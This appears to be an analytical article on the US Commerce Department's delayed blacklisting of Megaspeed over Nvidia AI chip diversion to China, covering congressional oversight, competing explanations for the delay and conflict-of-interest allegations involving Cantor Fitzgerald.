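The defence bill is a good vehicle for other legislation because Congress passes one every year and a president can't veto only part of it. Trump vetoed the whole bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But negotiators can drop a provision until the final text is agreed. In December 2025 they left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, after Nvidia lobbied against it. None of the three bills was known to have become law by early December 2026.

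### What changes in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, seventeen days after Lutnick's hearing, with Christmas in between. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Republicans therefore have little time to follow up on what Lutnick says.

Democrats won the Senate in November and will take over its committees. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee. If the committee keeps its rule that a majority vote can authorise subpoenas, Democrats will not need Republican support for them. Democrats on the Finance Committee will also be able to compel answers, which they could not do when they opened their investigation.

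Warren could already request licence records as the senior minority member. With a majority, Democrats could also vote to publish them, as Mast's committee did in November. Records about Megaspeed may require a subpoena because so few of its purchases went through licensing. Scott's preservation order is meant to ensure those records still exist when somebody demands them.

If an official defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump and is also running the Megaspeed case, decides whether to prosecute. The law that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas does not cover officials who refuse on grounds that the administration has authorised. The Senate has more dependable ways to apply pressure indirectly, such as holding up Trump's nominees or attaching conditions to Commerce's budget.

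Congress will probably find it hardest to learn what Trump told Lutnick. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, a right to keep advice from their staff confidential, and the reported conversations of May, August and 5 November are exactly what it is meant to protect. Lutnick can answer voluntarily on 17 December if Trump lets him. If he declines, the new majority may have to go through a long court case to learn whether he disobeyed the president or persuaded him.

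## December 2026: Public Citizen's timeline and the explanations for the delay

While Congress waited for Lutnick to testify, outside groups were piecing together what his department had done. On 1 December 2026, Public Citizen published a timeline titled *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Ralph Nader founded the Washington consumer advocacy group in 1971, and it campaigns against corporate influence on government. The title states the group's thesis that the department and the man who runs it are to blame. The accompanying press release, *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Handled The Nvidia Scandal* (2026), uses the more neutral verb "handled".

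The release, which Targeted News Service also carried, begins with the "nearly two years" in which Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI technology from Nvidia and became its largest customer in South-East Asia. If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, or in October at the latest, most of those two years fell under President Biden, and Lutnick was in office for only the last four to eight months. He is much more open to criticism for the period that followed, when Megaspeed had lost its main supplier but was still not on the Entity List.

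In an earlier review of financial disclosures from about 110 of Trump's senior appointees at the Commerce Department, Public Citizen counted 30 with significant conflicts of interest. The group itself decided which conflicts were significant, and having a conflict doesn't show that an official acted on it.

A day later, Lee (2026) published the timeline *Nvidia Chips to China* on Just Security, a law and national security site based at New York University. It covers the "warnings, actions, and inactions" of the whole Trump administration. This wider scope is fairer to Lutnick, because a history of the administration also has to account for a president who reportedly heard the intelligence about Alice Huang twice before November 2026, and for other departments that may never have formally proposed a listing.

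On 3 December Common Dreams' *Watchdog Probe Aims to Expose Web of Influence* (2026) reported that American Oversight was investigating Nvidia's influence on the administration. The watchdog group uses the Freedom of Information Act to get government records, and often sues for them. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, so even if the group had filed one that day, an answer would not have been due until January, after Lutnick's hearing. Commerce could also withhold records that reveal internal deliberations or whose release might interfere with the criminal case. Those exemptions don't apply to Congress, so it is more likely to see the important documents first.

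### What rests on documents

Public Trust Tracker lists 35 events and 78 sources in its chronology but still puts the case at "Reported", the first of its five stages. It traces three of the events to a single New York Times article: Nvidia's approach to the investigators, the reported pause in Commerce's inquiry, and Trump's briefing in October 2025. Timelines that repeat these events therefore don't independently confirm them.

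The main claims about Commerce differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 | Joint statement by Commerce and Justice | None needed |
| BIS added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year | Federal Register | Kessler did not dispute the gap in July |
| Other departments wanted Megaspeed listed | Bessent, on the record | The joint statement did not address it |
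| Nvidia's lawyer asked investigators about the case | Unnamed official, then partly the lawyer's own testimony | Commerce says it acted by the book |
| Justice asked Commerce to pause its inquiry | Unnamed sources | The departments say only that Justice took the lead |
| Trump approved action three times | Unnamed sources | No immediate comment from Commerce |
| Bessent confronted Lutnick on 5 November | Unnamed sources at more than one outlet | Commerce calls it false |

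The documents mostly establish what Commerce did and when. Almost everything about why Lutnick held back comes from anonymous sources, some of whom probably work for his rivals.

Commerce's defenders would add that the department found the suspicious activity itself, inspected Megaspeed and then supported a criminal case. They could also say that Biden's officials opened the investigation and left office without listing the company. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that a Commerce official has denied that senior staff told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. These are good answers to the charge that Commerce ignored Megaspeed or protected it from investigation, but they don't explain why BIS took so long to blacklist it.

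### Caution about the trade truce

BIS agents visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, and BIS listed the company 517 days later. Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce on 30 October 2025, 128 days after the visit. The truce can therefore explain at most three-quarters of the delay.

Before the truce, BIS was still willing to blacklist Chinese organisations, and it added 23 in a single round in September 2025. But the first few months of the delay are the easiest to excuse, since officials needed time to study Nvidia's sales records and whatever the inspectors had found.

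The truce explanation has the best evidence for the period after October. BIS stopped adding companies, and Reuters' sources said Commerce had held off on adding more than 100 to avoid provoking Beijing. By Caputo and Curi's account, Lutnick gave the same reason on 5 November, when he warned Trump of a trade war. That motive would explain both the general pause and the treatment of Megaspeed.

The warning may have been more reasonable than Megaspeed's Singapore address suggests. The listing that BIS eventually published also named Apex, a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of China's most important technology companies. If Commerce expected from the start that a proper listing would have to include Megaspeed's largest known customer, it had more reason to worry about Beijing.

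Still, Lutnick disagreed with Rubio, whose department is responsible for foreign policy, and with the officials who had negotiated with China. It was not improper for him to weigh the effect on trade talks, but he was overruling the people whose job was to judge that effect.

The listing now tests his prediction. The two governments' latest suspensions expire in January 2027, so Beijing could still respond by letting some of its own lapse.

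### Protecting the criminal investigation

Prosecutors often prefer other agencies to stay quiet while they build a case. A public blacklisting can prompt suspects to destroy records or move money, and any facts the government publishes can help the defence prepare. The Times's sources said the Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause its own inquiry in late 2025, which makes this explanation plausible.

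However, Megaspeed already knew that it was under investigation, so a listing would have told it little new about the case. American agents had visited its premises, Singapore's police had interviewed its chief executive and taken her passport, and a Megaspeed lawyer had discussed the Singapore case with Nvidia's executives.

A request to pause the inquiry would also not automatically have stopped a listing, because Commerce's enforcement agents gather evidence while the End-User Review Committee votes on additions to the list. Prosecutors could have asked the committee to wait too, but nobody has reported that they did, and Commerce has not given this as its reason for the delay.

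BIS eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal case was still open, which shows that the two could coexist, at least by then. The case had been front-page news for two weeks, so there was much less secrecy to protect than in the spring.

Earlier cases show that BIS doesn't have to wait for prosecutors:

- It listed ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in March 2016 over sales to Iran. The investigation dated from 2012, and ZTE did not plead guilty until March 2017.
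- It listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, in October 2018, days before prosecutors unsealed an indictment for stealing trade secrets.
- It listed Huawei in May 2019, four months after prosecutors had announced charges against it. They added racketeering charges the following year.

ZTE is the closest parallel because BIS acted before anyone had charged the company. BIS published internal ZTE documents that described how to evade American controls. It then temporarily eased the restrictions in return for ZTE's cooperation, so the listing gave the government leverage. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024, and that case shows the risk of acting early, or perhaps only how much the standards of proof for a listing and a conviction differ.

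These examples show that BIS can list a company while a criminal case is open. They don't establish how often BIS holds off at prosecutors' request, because those decisions leave no public record.

### Should BIS have acted when the investigation began?

Stephen Wilcox, the former BIS official who thinks Megaspeed belonged on the list from the day the investigation started, goes much further. Cameron reports that Wilcox would "absolutely" blame Lutnick, Kessler and the wider administration if chips reached China.

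Wilcox's standard would put some of the blame on Biden administration officials, whom he did not mention. They were the first to fail to meet it, since the investigation started in 2024. The standard is also stricter than BIS's past practice, because ZTE stayed off the list for about four years after investigators began looking into its exports.

The case is stronger for the second half of 2025, after BIS had visited Megaspeed and questioned Alice Huang. BIS has not cited any new evidence from 2026 as decisive.

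BIS could also have taken the smaller step of adding Megaspeed to its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose honesty it could not confirm, often because an end-use check was inconclusive. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for sales to these companies, and must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that don't need a licence. Listing Megaspeed would have been appropriate if the inspectors left Singapore without knowing where the servers were. It would also have warned other suppliers without accusing the company of diversion.

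### Nvidia's own ban on sales

Nvidia's own ban may have made a listing seem less urgent, as the joint statement suggested. But the ban did not bind other suppliers, and one order in Megaspeed's records shows why that mattered.

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) draws on the documents Reuters reviewed, including the $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier with links to Inspur. Commerce blacklisted Inspur itself in 2023.

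The first GB300 systems reached customers in July 2025, so the supplier can't have delivered any to Megaspeed before then. Nvidia says its ban began in June. The records show that Megaspeed approved the contract, but they don't show whether the machines arrived. If they did, Megaspeed got some of Nvidia's newest products after Nvidia had supposedly cut it off. The order may instead have fallen through, perhaps because of the ban.

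Megaspeed also had a strong incentive to look for other suppliers. Its agreements with Apex covered computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times, more than two years after the later of the two dates for Nvidia's ban. A company with customers committed that far ahead needs new machines and spare parts, and may lose a lot of money if it can't find them.

Nvidia's ban is a reasonable explanation for a short delay but a poor one for a delay of more than a year. To rely on the ban, Commerce would have had to trust Nvidia to police Megaspeed, a customer Nvidia had approved within four days.

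### Lutnick's closeness to Nvidia

Some of Lutnick's critics suspect that he was doing Nvidia a favour. The company's general counsel reportedly spoke to administration officials, including Lutnick, several times a day during the H200 campaign. Caputo and Curi also write that Jensen Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick of his argument for selling China less powerful chips.

That argument does not justify leaving Megaspeed alone. It depends on selling Chinese companies chips that are good enough to buy but not the best, and Megaspeed's records include large orders for Blackwells. A Chinese company that can get Blackwells through a middleman has less reason to buy a licensed H200, and the US government collects its 25% only on the licensed sale. If Lutnick believed in his policy, he had a reason to want Megaspeed shut out.

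Nvidia's interests were mixed too. It says it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. If so, Nvidia would have lost few direct sales from a listing. But a listing would have publicly identified one of its official cloud partners as a diversion risk and raised questions about how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, which gave Nvidia good reason to prefer silence in 2025 and 2026.

No public evidence shows that Nvidia asked Lutnick to keep Megaspeed off the list. The closest evidence is Teter's unsuccessful approach to the investigators in August 2025. The pause in listings also protected many companies besides Megaspeed, which fits a general policy towards China better than a private favour.

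Lutnick's contact with Nvidia may have mattered less directly. An official who hears from a company every day, and agrees with most of what it says, may be slow to believe that its customers are smugglers. This explanation is hard to prove, but it doesn't require anyone to have asked for anything.

Lutnick seems to have chosen not to act, whether or not that was a good decision. According to press accounts, White House and intelligence officials had pressed him about Megaspeed since autumn 2025, and he argued against acting when the matter reached Trump. These accounts weaken the explanation in Schaller (2026), an opinion column in *Lutnick*, which attributes the delay to neglect and describes him as "asleep at the wheel".

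### The Cantor Fitzgerald allegations

In a letter on 17 November to Lutnick's son Brandon, now chairman of Cantor Fitzgerald, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asked whether the secretary had compromised national security "to make money for his adult children and Cantor Fitzgerald". After leaving the firm in February 2025, the secretary transferred his stake in it to trusts for his children.

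The Democrats' suspicion is partly about Nvidia shares. According to a CNBC analysis summarised in *Lutnicks Familienfirma halbierte ihren Nvidia-Bestand* (Dobler, 2026), Cantor's reported holding fell from 3.57 million shares to 1.78 million at the end of March 2026. The Democrats pointed out that the firm cut its holding while US officials were examining whether Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang. They also argued that Lutnick's inaction on Megaspeed kept Nvidia's share price up.

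Their letter values the original stake of more than 3.5 million shares at over $1.3 billion. Nvidia shares cost about $139 when the Senate confirmed Lutnick, so 3.5 million of them would have been worth roughly $490 million. The higher figure may include options or use the price on a different date, but it makes the holding look much larger than it would at the confirmation-date price.

Cantor says the fall reflects clients closing swap positions, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). In such a swap, a bank pays a client whatever the client would have earned by owning a share, and the client pays the bank if the share price falls. The bank usually buys the shares so that it doesn't lose money when they rise, then sells them when the client ends the swap. If this is what happened, the sales followed from the clients' decisions, and Cantor had little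 of its own money exposed to changes in Nvidia's price.

The Democrats also offered no evidence that Lutnick or anyone else had told Cantor about the intelligence, which their theory requires. Cantor kept half the shares and, by the Democrats' own account, was strongly encouraging its clients to buy Nvidia stock. A firm that expected a scandal might sell quietly while recommending the stock to others, but it would be odd to keep so much of it.

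The firm's business in South-East Asia is a more serious problem. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick’s Chip Rules Could Boost Family Business* (2026) quotes a New York Times report about A201, a data centre in southern Malaysia that is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Its operator is a Cantor client. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* (2026) identifies the operator as the Singapore company Bitdeer and the planned customer as Tencent. The Times described the arrangement as legal, but Lutnick was working on rules that could change that. Kern's *Lutnick will Chip-Regeln lockern* (2026) also reports that he was pushing for looser rules that would affect his former firm's business partners.

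The rule that BIS issued days later was a setback for A201. At roughly $50,000 for each Blackwell chip and its share of the server, $300 million would buy about 6,000 chips. Their combined processing performance would be 216 million units, eighteen times the level at which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence. Bitdeer can still apply for a licence, so the rule doesn't necessarily end the project.

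Political Wire picked up the Times report early on 15 November, the same date as the BIS press release that credited that rule to Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce was facing a story about its secretary's family business, so it had an obvious reason to emphasise that others had written the rule. The timing may be a coincidence, and Commerce has not explained the wording.

Cantor's business is a weaker explanation for the treatment of Megaspeed. The Democrats did not accuse Cantor of doing business with Megaspeed. Bitdeer, a Cantor client, planned to sell the same kind of service to the same kind of customer, so blacklisting Megaspeed might have helped it by removing a competitor. The explanation would be stronger if Lutnick feared that a listing would lead to a crackdown on every data centre in the region that served Chinese companies. Nobody has produced evidence that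 he had this fear, and the Times reported that it had found no evidence that Cantor's investments influenced him.

Commerce says Lutnick divested and followed his ethics agreement, while Cantor calls the claims inaccurate. Neither reply fully resolves the concern. The main criminal conflict-of-interest law covers investments held by an official, a spouse or a minor child, but not those held by an adult child. Lutnick could comply by handing the firm to his sons, though most fathers would still care whether their sons' business did well. The same law exempts the president. The Democrats noted that Trump reported buying up to $5 million of Nvidia stock in May 2025, days before his administration dropped Biden's AI diffusion rule.

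The Democrats asked Cantor to hand over, by 1 December, its internal messages and its messages to clients about likely export controls on Nvidia customers such as Megaspeed. Those could show whether anyone at the firm knew in advance what Commerce would do. But the letter's signers were in the minority on their committees and could not force the firm to comply.
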